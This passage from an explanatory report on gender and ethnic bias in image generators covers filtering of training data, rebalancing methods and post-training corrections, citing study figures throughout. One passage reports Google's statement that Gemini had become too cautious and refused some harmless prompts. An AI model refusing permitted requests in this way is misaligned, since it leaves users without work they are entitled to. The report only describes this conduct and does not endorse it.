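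OpenAI continued training the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, and its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model on the prompts that had shown bias. With the weights included in the word count, the 14% reduction for "woman" and the 6% reduction for "man" both shrank to changes of about 1%, in opposite directions. (The post swaps the two words when it reports this result, so it is unclear which of them ended up slightly above its original frequency.)

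A perfect repair of this kind only restores the original skew. If women were 30% of the CEOs before filtering, they are 30% again after the repair. OpenAI says that fixing the bias in the original data was beyond the scope of this work. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a separate step that OpenAI later added for prompts like "firefighter" that don't specify race or gender.

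Reweighting can't restore variety either. If a filter removes nine out of ten pictures of female swimmers, each remaining picture can be given ten times the weight, but the model still trains on the same few pools and poses. If the filter removes all of them, no pictures are left to reweight. The word count also covers only one concept at a time. Reweighting with a weak classifier might restore how often women appear overall while leaving female CEOs too rare, and OpenAI published no counts for pairs of concepts.

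### What later systems disclose

For its next generator, OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It did this to enlarge the training set and reduce the model's bias against generating women, who were overrepresented among the sexual images that the old filters removed. Keeping more images also preserves variety that reweighting the remaining ones can't restore. But the card doesn't report how many images the change saved or how much it altered the output.

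The same card reports that people in early users' DALL·E 3 pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor", compared with 79% for the newer GPT-4o generator. The two DALL·E 3 results show opposite gender skews, probably because early users' prompts differed from those in the later test. Neither result shows the effect of filtering, because neither compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

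OpenAI has since disclosed less about how it filters training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers the blocking of prompts and finished images but not the filtering of training data. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions "rigorous filtering" and safety classifiers but gives no removal rates or demographic results. No public figures comparable to the 14% and 6% exist for OpenAI's current generators.

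### Filters for quality

Safety filters removed about 5% of the data for DALL·E 2, but quality filters often remove most of a dataset, so even a mild preference in a quality filter can affect many more images. One common type, used by LAION, drops image-text pairs with a low CLIP score. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a public web collection, and kept the top 30%, as the collection's developers had done.

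They then looked at about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face software had found exactly one face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The gap was similar with a second labelling method, with 25% of women and 28% of men passing the filter. The filter also favoured the more common gender at each age. Girls and very young women passed more often than males of the same age, while older women passed less often than older men. The pairing of women with youth in LAION-5B may therefore come partly from LAION's own filter.

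The paper calls this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that groups that start with fewer images also lose a larger share of them. It holds for gender and, roughly, for languages, since English captions were the most common and the most likely to pass. It doesn't hold consistently for ethnicity. Images that CLIP associated with White people made up two thirds of the total, but they passed less often than images it associated with Black or Latino people. Images it associated with Asian people passed least often.

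Captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed the CLIP filter more often when they also contained words for women, while those containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often with words for men. This is probably because CLIP gives higher scores to familiar combinations. Qu and Xie's finding that CLIP recognizes objects less accurately in rare pairings fits this explanation. If it is right, a CLIP filter disproportionately removes unusual pairings, which are already the hardest for a generator to learn.

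Some of the gaps in these word lists may be due to chance, because the team picked the largest ones from many words, some of which appeared in little more than 100 captions. The men's list, for example, includes "Texas" and "comfortable." Hong and colleagues add that differences in pass rates don't prove that CLIP reacts to the group itself. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text.

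CLIP filtering can also affect a generator through its text encoder. Ghate found that associations were about 0.6 standard deviations stronger, on the paper's scale, in CLIP models trained on data selected by neural networks than in those trained on baseline datasets. That scale includes both social associations and harmless ones, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so only part of the increase is social bias.

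Aesthetic filters can have the opposite effect. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, and Stability AI used data selected with it to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women were overrepresented in the smaller set, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. The smaller set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" and none with "non-binary".

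Combining a safety filter that removes images of women with an aesthetic filter that favours them might balance the totals, but it wouldn't restore the lost pairings of women with other concepts. The aesthetic predictor gives higher scores to portraits, landscapes and city views, so the filtered set can have a larger share of portraits of women but fewer pictures of women repairing engines.

The predictor also gives high scores to a narrow range of art. The team scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 reached 6.5. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. This is partly because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and many museum objects are pots or sculptures. None of the 30,011 images of Greek and Roman art reached 6.5 either. The predictor's training also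 matters. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, and LAION's founder weighted the sources by his own "subjective taste". The cut-off of 6.5 is extreme, keeping about one image in 1,900, so lower cut-offs should distort the data less.

### Removing chosen pairings

If filters can accidentally change how often concepts appear together, developers could also use them to remove harmful pairings, such as sexualized pictures of a particular group or captions that link an ethnicity with crime. The closest disclosed example is DALL·E 3's narrower filters, but they targeted kinds of content rather than specific pairings, and OpenAI gave no figures.

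According to Ghate, the creators of some datasets, such as Conceptual 12M, removed names or mentions of social groups from the text. Removing this text doesn't change the pictures, so if most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a generator can still learn that pairing. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024), a generator repaints the people in a photograph several times, and filters pick the version with the best quality and least bias. This method selects among synthetic images, so it doesn't show what happens when someone removes a pairing from web data.

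Filtering can remove useful training examples. In LAION-400M, Middle Eastern people appear with crime words about three times as often as expected from their overall share of the dataset. Reaching the expected level by deletion alone would mean removing about two thirds of the images that pair them with crime words. A word filter can't distinguish the images that show suspects from those that don't. A generator trained on the remaining images might produce fewer Middle Eastern criminals for neutral prompts, but it would also have fewer examples for "a Middle Eastern judge at a trial".

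When harmful images are rare, a filter can remove more harmless images than harmful ones. Suppose 0.1% of 400 million images show a harmful pairing, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It removes 360,000 harmful images and about four million harmless ones. Raising the threshold for flagging an image keeps more of the harmless images but misses more of the harmful ones. CommonPool's developers filtered out sexual content, but Hong and colleagues estimated that its 12.8 billion pairs still contained more than six million with sexually explicit text.

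Removing a pairing from the training data also doesn't guarantee that a generator will stop drawing it. Models can combine concepts they learned separately, and a text encoder trained on other data may still connect the two. A filter could also unintentionally weaken related pairings. To test these effects directly, researchers could train two generators on the same images, except for one pairing removed from one set, and compare how often that pairing and related ones appear in the output. OpenAI's comparison of two GLIDE models comes closest, but its filters removed 5% of the dataset for many reasons, so it can't show the effect of removing a single pairing.

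## Does rebalancing the training data work?

Rebalancing usually reduces a skew without removing it. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP rather than image generators. In the most direct test on generators, extra training on gender-balanced images raised the share of women in Stable Diffusion 1.5's output from 31% to 47% but had almost no effect on Stable Diffusion XL.

Developers can try to remove representation bias by making the chosen groups equally frequent in the training data, or association bias by making a person's group independent of concepts such as occupations.

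### Four ways to balance a table

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of nurses and engineers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Engineer | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

Counting each woman 1.19 times and each man 0.86 times gives both groups a total of 500. Women would still make up 93% of the nurses and 13% of the engineers, so this removes the representation bias but not the association bias. To remove both, women have to make up half of each occupation. A developer could do one of the following:

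- Drop images until the larger group in each occupation is as small as the other. This keeps 80 nurses and 120 engineers, or 200 of the 1,000 images.
- Repeat each picture of a male nurse or a female engineer nine times. The dataset grows to 1,800 images but still has only 40 different male nurses.
- Reweight the images in the loss. The weight is the share that a combination should have, divided by the share it has. Male nurses should make up 20% of the dataset and make up 4%, so each gets a weight of 5. Female engineers also get 5 (30% divided by 6%), and everyone else gets 5/9.
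- Add 320 pictures of male nurses and 480 of female engineers, by collecting or generating them.

OpenAI's weights for DALL·E 2 restored proportions that a filter had disturbed, whereas these weights create proportions that the data never had. Large weights have a cost, because a few images then determine much of the result. The effective sample size measures this cost:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

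In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5²) = 360. An average over the weighted dataset is about as precise as one over 360 equally weighted images. Repeating images from the smaller group also gives 360, while dropping images from the larger group leaves 200.

By this measure, reweighting is better than dropping. But a large network may fit every training example perfectly, and then the weights no longer matter. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think this is less of a problem when a model trains on billions of examples and sees each one only a few times. They still chose to drop examples, because earlier studies had found that dropping tends to work better.

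Real datasets can have too few examples to rebalance. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) used a collection of biographies with 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, but only 173 male and 973 female paralegals. The researchers needed 1,100 examples of each occupation at several gender ratios. An even split required 550 male paralegals, more than three times as many as they had, so they made more by changing the gender in existing biographies. Making the same change in a photograph requires altering the person's appearance.

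### Multi-Modal Moment Matching

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed an algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), to calculate the weights when there are too many groups and concepts to do it by hand.

First, a classifier labels gender and occupation in each image, and a text search looks for them in the caption. M4 keeps the two sets of labels separate because merging them can hide a skew. In the team's invented example, there are two groups of four people. If a label counts whenever it appears in either the image or the caption, two people in each group have the occupation, which looks balanced. But by the image labels alone, only two people have the occupation, and both are in the same group.

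Next, M4 looks for a weight q for each example that satisfies two kinds of constraint. Let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 for a nurse and 0 for anyone else. The constraints are

representation: |average of q × (s − π)| ≤ a small tolerance

association: |average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ a small tolerance

The first constraint is first-order because it depends only on how often a group appears. The second is second-order because it depends on a pair of concepts, and M4 requires one such constraint for every combination of group and concept.

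With a target of one half, each woman in the table adds 0.5 and each man subtracts 0.5. If all the weights are 1, the representation average is (210 − 290) / 1,000 = −0.08. The association average is (180 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.16 for nurses and −0.24 for engineers. With weights of 5 and 5/9, all three averages become zero, which is enough to make gender and occupation independent because s and y can only be 0 or 1.

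Many sets of weights can satisfy the constraints, so M4 picks the set closest to a common value η, the share of the data that the developer wants to keep. It minimizes

½ × average of u × (q − η)² + V × (total violation of the constraints)

Here u is the usefulness of an example, such as its image quality, and V sets how strictly the constraints apply. Because violations only add a penalty, the algorithm still gives an answer when no weights satisfy everything. For a single example, the solution is

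q = η − (penalties + μ) / u

M4 limits this value to between zero and a chosen maximum. The correction μ keeps the average weight at η. The algorithm goes through the data one example at a time, adjusting the penalties after each one. After too many examples of female nurses, it raises the penalty on that combination, so the next female nurse gets a lower weight. Finally, it keeps each example with a probability equal to its weight.

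A developer could keep at most 20% of the images in the toy table this way. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could keep 90% of their web data, presumably because most web images don't show anyone in the occupations they balanced.

### What balancing did to CLIP

The team trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on only the original data or only the balanced data, and switched others from one to the other after 10% or 90% of training.

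To test representation bias, the researchers gave the models 8,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the probabilities of "man" and "woman". Most of these pictures contain no evidence of gender, so a neutral model should favour neither word. Training on balanced data reduced the preference for one word over the other. The result depended on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Briefly fine-tuning an existing model (training it further) on balanced data can therefore correct this kind of bias.

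Associations between gender and occupation changed more slowly. They weakened in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so a short period at the end weakened them only slightly. The general preference for "man" may shift faster because it is a single tendency, while the associations involve many occupations. The team recommends balancing the data from the start.

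Even that left much of the bias in place. In a longer experiment, the researchers trained SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP, on ten billion examples. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often it chose each gender, in percentage points, for the most skewed occupation:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
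|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was still about 65 to 35.

Balancing also made the CLIP models better at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. The researchers traced this to the loss of people from the data. Balancing removed about 10% of all examples but reduced the number of detected adults by about 25%. Few pictures in ImageNet, a classification test, are about people, while about 40% of the pictures in COCO, a retrieval test, have captions that mention them. When the researchers instead removed pictures of people at random, classification again improved and retrieval again got worse.

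The SigLIP model, which was trained on better-filtered data, avoided this trade-off. The share of COCO images for which it ranked a correct caption in its top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the CLIP models, balancing had no significant effect on how well they recognized gender. This matters for image generators because a text encoder that couldn't distinguish "female nurse" from "male nurse" would be useless even if it were fair.

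### Clothes, tools and other proxies

A dataset can have equal numbers of female and male engineers, but their clothing can still be correlated with gender. Suppose a balanced dataset has 500 female and 500 male engineers, and 100 of the women and 400 of the men wear hard hats. A generator that matched this data would produce equal numbers of women and men for "an engineer", but 80% men for "an engineer in a hard hat". Balancing hard hats by gender across the whole dataset might not fix this, because women could wear them more often than men in pictures of people who aren't engineers.

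Concepts that link a group to an occupation in this way are called proxies. They can also influence a model through pictures of other things. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of pilots. Cockpits look like machines, so if machines appear mostly with men in other pictures, the model may associate pilots with men even if half the pilots in the data are women.

The team asked a language model for likely proxies and got 42, including "suit", "briefcase", "scrubs" and "tools". Making gender independent of these as well reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger representations and more training. But it made the association between gender and occupation worse than balancing occupations alone, probably because the extra constraints conflicted with the original ones. The paper also notes that balancing only some proxies can strengthen the remaining dependence.

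### Training generators on balanced images

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that they tested only models like CLIP, not generators. Their results are relevant to generators that use CLIP as a text encoder, but the team didn't train a generator with a balanced encoder to measure the effect.

The most direct evidence on generators is still *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, a 2023 study by the AI company Runway. The team combined 170 professions with 57 ethnicities, different ages and a roughly equal number of women and men, and had Stable Diffusion XL generate 89,000 images. It then fine-tuned two generators on them, once with captions that stated gender and ethnicity and once with captions that left them out. These are the shares of women for 340 neutral prompts, with ten images each:

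| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned, gender in captions | 47% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned, gender left out | 61% | 38% |

The researchers don't know why the two models responded so differently. One likely reason is that the training images came from Stable Diffusion XL itself. When the captions mentioned gender, that model was learning to produce pictures it could already produce from the same descriptions.

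Half the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed women, but 61% of the generated images did when the captions left gender out. Guidance could be the cause, since it changes the proportions a model has learned. The study's fairness test would flag 61% men but not 61% women, because it requires at least 0.8 women for every man and sets no upper limit.

The skin tones in the training images also affected the results. Before fine-tuning, 81% of the people generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 had light skin, 2% medium and 18% dark. Fine-tuning on 11,900 images of people with dark skin raised the dark share to 81%. Fine-tuning on about 35,600 images balanced across the three tones gave 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark. These percentages are approximate, since the program that labelled the images identified skin tone correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% for gender.

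*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) used similar data, training a correction for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equal numbers of synthetic images per group. Two genders, four races and two age groups make 16 combinations, or 16,000 images at 1,000 each. Each additional attribute with two values doubles the number of images.

In medicine, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared three generators, one of which adjusts the weights of patient subgroups during training. The study is about generating images for specified patient groups, so it doesn't show how a generator depicts gender when the prompt doesn't specify it.

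There are few tests on generators, probably partly because of cost and access. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that training-based methods need the data or the model's parameters, and often expensive fine-tuning.

### Repainted photographs

Researchers can also change only the person in an existing photograph instead of generating a whole picture. This produces a counterfactual pair, two pictures that show the same scene and activity but differ in the person's gender. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) repainted people this way, changed the matching words in the captions (for example, "policeman" to "policewoman"), and used the results to fine-tune CLIP. *They're All Doctors* (2024) gave the original and repainted pictures of each profession the same gender-neutral caption.

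Mixing repainted and real photographs can create a new skew. To balance the toy table, a developer would add 320 synthetic images of male nurses to the 40 real ones. About 89% of the images of male nurses would then be synthetic, but none of the images of female nurses would be, so small flaws typical of synthetic images would become a sign that a nurse is male.

*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* found this problem in captioning models. Its real and repainted test sets had the same ratio of men to women, but models trained on a mixture of real and repainted images predicted "woman" much more often for the repainted set. Models trained only on synthetic images gave consistent predictions, because the flaws were spread equally across the groups. A generator trained on such a mixture might learn to draw one group with a more artificial look, though the study didn't test generators.

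### Rewriting the captions

Developers can also rewrite captions to change which pictures influence the output for a gender-neutral prompt. In Seshadri and colleagues' sample, only about 9% of the mechanics with gender-neutral captions were women. Replacing "female mechanic" and "male mechanic" with "mechanic" everywhere would raise this to 17.6%, women's share of all the mechanics, without adding pictures. But the generator would then have no examples left for the prompt "female mechanic".

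Giving each image several captions could avoid this, since one could state gender and another leave it out. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training generators, found that several synthetic captions per image improved performance, especially when images were scarce. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried neutral wording with CLIP, replacing words like "she" with "the person", and found that this largely avoided the changes in quality caused by dropping pictures of people.

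*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024) compared four sets of captions and found that gender bias increased with the amount of detail. On its bias measure, the short human-written captions from COCO scored 0, while the detailed synthetic captions of ShareGPT4V scored 17.4. For example, how often the detailed captions mentioned a visible handbag depended strongly on the person's gender. Captioning models trained on the more detailed sets also showed more bias. Many new image generators are trained on detailed synthetic captions, so they could be affected too, but this study tested only captioning models.

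### Balancing concepts during training

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) introduced the IMBA loss, which balances concepts while a generator trains, without counting them first. The researchers began by testing whether balance matters for unusual combinations. They chose two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in their data, "piano" with "submarine" and "volcano" with "twins". They then fine-tuned a generator on separate pictures of the two concepts and asked for both in one image:

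| Pair | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano–submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano–submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano–submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano–twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano–twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano–twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Removing most pictures of the common concept raised the success rate, while using five times as much data in the same proportions hardly helped. Each success rate comes from only 25 captions, but the improvement is large and appears for both pairs. Balance may not be the whole explanation, because all the models trained for the same number of steps. As a result, the rare concept came up about 50 times as often during training on the balanced piano–submarine set as on the unbalanced ones.

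The IMBA loss gives more weight to rare concepts automatically. During training, the network predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the caption and once with an empty prompt. The empty-prompt prediction leans towards whatever is common in the data, so its error tends to be larger for rare concepts. The method uses that error as a weight:

weight = |actual noise − prediction with an empty prompt|^0.8

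loss = weight × (actual noise − prediction with the caption)²

If the first error is twice as large in one part of an image as in another, that part counts about 1.74 times as much. The program calculates a separate weight for each region, so a submarine can get a higher weight than the man standing next to it. An exponent of 0 gives the ordinary loss, while an exponent of 2 badly shifted the colours in the team's images. The network also keeps learning the empty-prompt prediction, which makes up 10% of the total loss.

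The team trained two generators with a billion parameters each on the same 31 million image-text pairs, one with the ordinary loss and one with the IMBA loss. The IMBA loss raised the success rate from 46% to 63% on LC-Mis, a test of difficult combinations, and from 44% to 57% on a new test that combines common concepts with ones at least 100 times rarer. Using it only for the last quarter of training gave much smaller gains, to 52% and 46%. In a smaller comparison, weights based on counted frequencies raised success from 33% to 49%, and the IMBA loss raised it to 66%.

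The weight is only a rough measure of rarity. The paper acknowledges that weights can't be compared between images with different content or at different noise levels, and a complicated texture may be hard to predict without being rare.

The researchers did not test gender or ethnicity, and it isn't clear that the method would help. An empty prompt contains no information about occupation, so the weight can reflect that men or nurses are rare overall, but not that men are rare among nurses. In a dataset with many pictures of men but few of male nurses, the pictures of male nurses would get little extra weight for showing that rare combination.

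### Too many pairs to balance

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* covers 21,718 words, which form about 236 million pairs. If every caption in LAION-400M contained three of those words, an even distribution would give each pair only about five examples. Reweighting the captions can't produce that distribution, because many of the pairs never occur. The hard-hat example involves three concepts, and the same words form about 1.7 trillion groups of three.

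Qu and Xie call balancing all combinations intractable. A more practical solution would be to train on some rare pairs and hope the model learns to handle the rest. They tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet photographs with small pictures of other objects pasted in. Fine-tuning reduced the accuracy gap between common and rare pairs from 10 percentage points to 1 on new photographs edited in the same way.

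The benefit did not carry over to their main test set, the scenes generated by FLUX.1-dev, where fine-tuning on edited photographs was hardly better than fine-tuning on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the two sets may test different aspects of the model. CLIP may also have learned to ignore small pasted pictures, which would help with the first set but not the second.

A short list of pairs is much easier to balance. For two genders and 62 occupations, M4 needs 124 association constraints and two representation constraints. The list can't grow indefinitely, though, because the theoretical limit on how many examples the algorithm may need rises with the fourth power of the number of concepts. Doubling the number of concepts raises that limit sixteenfold, so someone has to decide which pairs matter enough to include.

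Developers of current generators balance their data, but mainly one concept at a time. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) sorts images into about 285,000 categories, of which the most common 2% account for over 30% of all occurrences. It keeps every image in categories with fewer than 100,000 images and thins out the larger ones. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) uses a similar number of tags and evens out the main categories and two levels of subcategories. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling across 10,000 categories.

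*PolyGen* (2026) uses the simplest rule of this kind to select captions for synthetic training data. If a concept appears more often than a threshold t, the rule assigns it a sampling probability of t divided by its count. With the paper's threshold of 30, a concept that appears 3,000 times gets a probability of 1%.

Randomly removing images of one concept doesn't change the proportion that also show another. If 400 of 1,000 nurse images show women and a developer keeps a random 500, about 200 of those will show women, which is still 40%. In addition to adding images for rare concepts, *Mage-Flow* (2026) adds them for "compositional cases".

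The choice of concepts also determines what gets balanced. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) takes its concepts from a thesaurus and an internal knowledge database from the messaging service WeChat, and a language model removes terms that are abstract or hard to picture. Each remaining concept gets a quota of images, which the developers adjust when tests during training reveal weaknesses. JoyAI-Image samples 20 to 50% more images from categories in which the model does badly. Neither report's account of its training data mentions balancing gender within occupations. Adjustments like these would add images of male nurses only if the developers tested how well the model generates them.

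## Can bias be corrected after training?

Developers can often correct bias in a trained generator for concepts they choose in advance. In one 2026 test, editing Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced the more common gender's share from about 90% to about 52%, averaged over four occupations. But corrections can overshoot or unintentionally change related concepts.

Cost is the main reason to correct bias after training. Smith and colleagues describe retraining a generator as often prohibitively expensive, and most users can't change the training data. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, add that every definition of fairness would need its own dataset and model, whereas a later correction can use a different target for each picture. Changing the sampler settings takes little effort and can change how skewed the pictures are, but it doesn't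 let developers choose a particular share for each group. They can do that by rewriting the prompt, steering the picture while it forms, or editing the trained model.

### Rewriting the prompt

A program can change the proportions of men and women in generated images by adding words to users' prompts, for example by changing "a doctor" to "a female doctor". In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the user's request as a more detailed prompt, and the generator receives only the new version. Early users' pictures tended to show young, white women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe a wider range of people when users didn't specify who should appear.

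On OpenAI's internal test of this behaviour, the new instructions raised the score only from 60.8 to 64.0. When a second language model rewrote the prompt again, the score rose to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second model, partly to avoid delays.

Rewriting a prompt can change what the user asked for. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. An added attribute can also spread to someone else in the picture. When a prompt described a woman playing the violin beside "an Asian man" with a guitar, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt didn't state her ethnicity. The word "African" didn't have this effect.

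Rewriting prompts works on closed models because it doesn't require access to their weights. Smith and colleagues call it a superficial patch, because the model keeps its associations and they affect images again when someone uses the model without the rewriter.

### When corrections overshoot

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, compared Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, both from Stability AI, with Meta's Emu and OpenAI's DALL·E 3. They generated 50 images per model for each of 30 prompts, nearly all of them professions, or about 6,000 in total, and classified the people by hand. These are the shares of men:

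| Prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade | Emu | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 100% | 100% | 98% | 22% |
| Surgeon | 98% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Scientist | 96% | 100% | 68% | 24% |

With 50 images, the random error in DALL·E 3's figure for CEOs is about 11 percentage points, far too little to explain the difference. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 prompts. Women made up 73% of the pilots it drew, compared with 5.8% of real airline pilots in a survey the paper cites.

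The service always returned a rewritten prompt along with the picture. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic, and it still rewrote the prompt when the researchers asked it not to. Hammad and Sowah suggest that OpenAI overcorrected. That is likely, but DALL·E 3 already tended to show women in its early trial, before OpenAI tuned the rewriting, so some of the female majority may come from the model itself. Comparing the same prompts with and without rewriting would distinguish the model's effect from the rewriting's, but the service didn't allow rewriting to be turned off.

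In OpenAI's own 2025 test, by contrast, DALL·E 3 drew 86% men. Neither source explains the discrepancy. The prompts differed, and OpenAI may have changed the rewriting between the tests or used different versions of it in ChatGPT and the developer interface. When a rewriter states the gender, the share of women depends mostly on how often it writes "woman", so a small change in its instructions could reverse the result.

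A correction can also add variety where the prompt rules it out. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating people, three weeks after launching the feature. Hammad and Sowah attribute the backlash against the feature to pictures of Black men as Nazis. In Google's statement, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) gives two reasons for the errors. Google had tuned the feature to vary the people it drew, but had made no allowance for prompts where variety was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't say whether "tuning" meant further training, rewriting prompts or something else, so it's unclear which method of correction failed.

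OpenAI later tested for this error with prompts like "the founding fathers", where the expected appearance is clear from history. OpenAI reports that the people matched expectations in 92% of cases for DALL·E 3 and 97% for the newer GPT-4o generator. The test didn't cover prompts that state an attribute. In those cases, OpenAI expects the model to do what the user asks, even if the result is historically inaccurate.

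It is less clear how OpenAI's 2026 systems handle this. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before producing a picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn requests for forbidden images into safe ones. On prompts designed to break the rules, it produced forbidden images 6.7% of the time before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. Neither the system card for Images 2.0 nor the September card for Images 2.5 mentions adding demographic attributes to prompts, and neither reports the gender or ethnicity of the people generated.

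### Steering during generation

Fair Diffusion, the 2023 method by Friedrich and colleagues, leaves the prompt alone and changes the denoising steps instead. A lookup table lists concepts with a known bias, such as "firefighter", along with instructions for correcting it. When a prompt contains one of these concepts, the program picks a gender at random. At each step it then pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. In simplified form, the rule is

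combined prediction = ordinary guidance ± s × ("female person" − "male person")

where s is the strength of the push and the random choice determines the sign.

If each sign has a 50% chance, about half the pictures should show women. A user who wants 70% women, or the same share as in a country's workforce, only has to change that probability. The actual share also depends on how often the steering succeeds. If it always works for men but only 90% of the time for women, an intended share of 50% women becomes 45%.

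The team tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations and counted anything from 46 to 54% women as fair. The median occupation fell within this range, both among those that had leaned female and among those that had leaned male, though some occupations were still outside it. Apart from the person's appearance, most of each picture stayed the same.

Bias for "dishwasher" was hard to correct, probably because the word also means a machine. A search of LAION-5B for "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" returned mostly machines. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. The method can only correct a bias that someone already knows about and can describe.

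Some later methods check the picture as it forms and steer it only if it is drifting towards the usual result. Smith and colleagues warn that steering can make generation considerably slower because it adds calculations at every step.

### Editing the model

CO-ALIGN, which Mansi and colleagues published in July 2026, changes the model's weights once, so generation afterwards is as fast as before. Earlier methods usually corrected either the text encoder or the denoising network. But the network has learned to work with the original encoder, so if only the encoder changes, the network receives unfamiliar input and may draw something that isn't a nurse at all. If only the network changes, the encoder still places "nurse" closer to "female nurse". CO-ALIGN therefore edits both:

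1. It measures how close "nurse" is to "female nurse" and "male nurse" in the text encoder.
2. It trains the encoder until "nurse" is equally close to both, while keeping the other two in place.
3. It measures the same distances in the denoising network. The network has no single list of numbers for "nurse", so the program finds the weights that most affect how well a generated picture matches the word. Two concepts are close if they depend on the same weights.
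4. It trains the network until "nurse" is equally close to both there as well.

Editing the encoder took about five minutes on one data-centre chip, and editing the network took about three hours.

The researchers compared five methods on how unbalanced their images were and how many images failed, meaning a multimodal model didn't recognize the requested concept in them. Debias-VL and a fine-tuning method act only on the text encoder, while UCE and Latent Directions act only on the network. All four produced more balanced images than the original model but also many more failures. CO-ALIGN, the fifth, had the lowest imbalance and few failures, but the paper is inconsistent about how few. It describes the failure rate as comparable to the original model's in one place and 88% lower in another.

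A separate test used 500 images each of nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists. The paper measures imbalance as

√[(share of women − ½)² + (share of men − ½)²]

which corresponds to the average splits in this table. FID measures how much the generated faces differ, as a group, from real photographs, and lower values are better.

| Method | Acts on | Gender split | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
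| Original model | – | 90/10 | 120 |
| UCE | Network | 79/21 | 133 |
| Latent Directions | Network | 72/28 | 129 |
| Fine-tuning | Text encoder | 54/46 | 161 |
| DiffLens | Network | 53/47 | 113 |
| CO-ALIGN | Both | 52/48 | 99 |

The paper reports that CO-ALIGN improved gender balance by 30% over the next best method, DiffLens, but the difference is only about one percentage point. With 500 images per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would miss an even split by 1.8 points on average by chance, so the test can't show which method is better on gender. DiffLens did slightly better on age. CO-ALIGN's advantage was much clearer for race, where its imbalance score was 0.043 and the next best was 0.175.

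The FID values may overstate the gain in image quality. The real photographs include both women and men, so a more balanced set of generated faces can get a better score even if the individual pictures look no better.

### Changing one concept disturbs others

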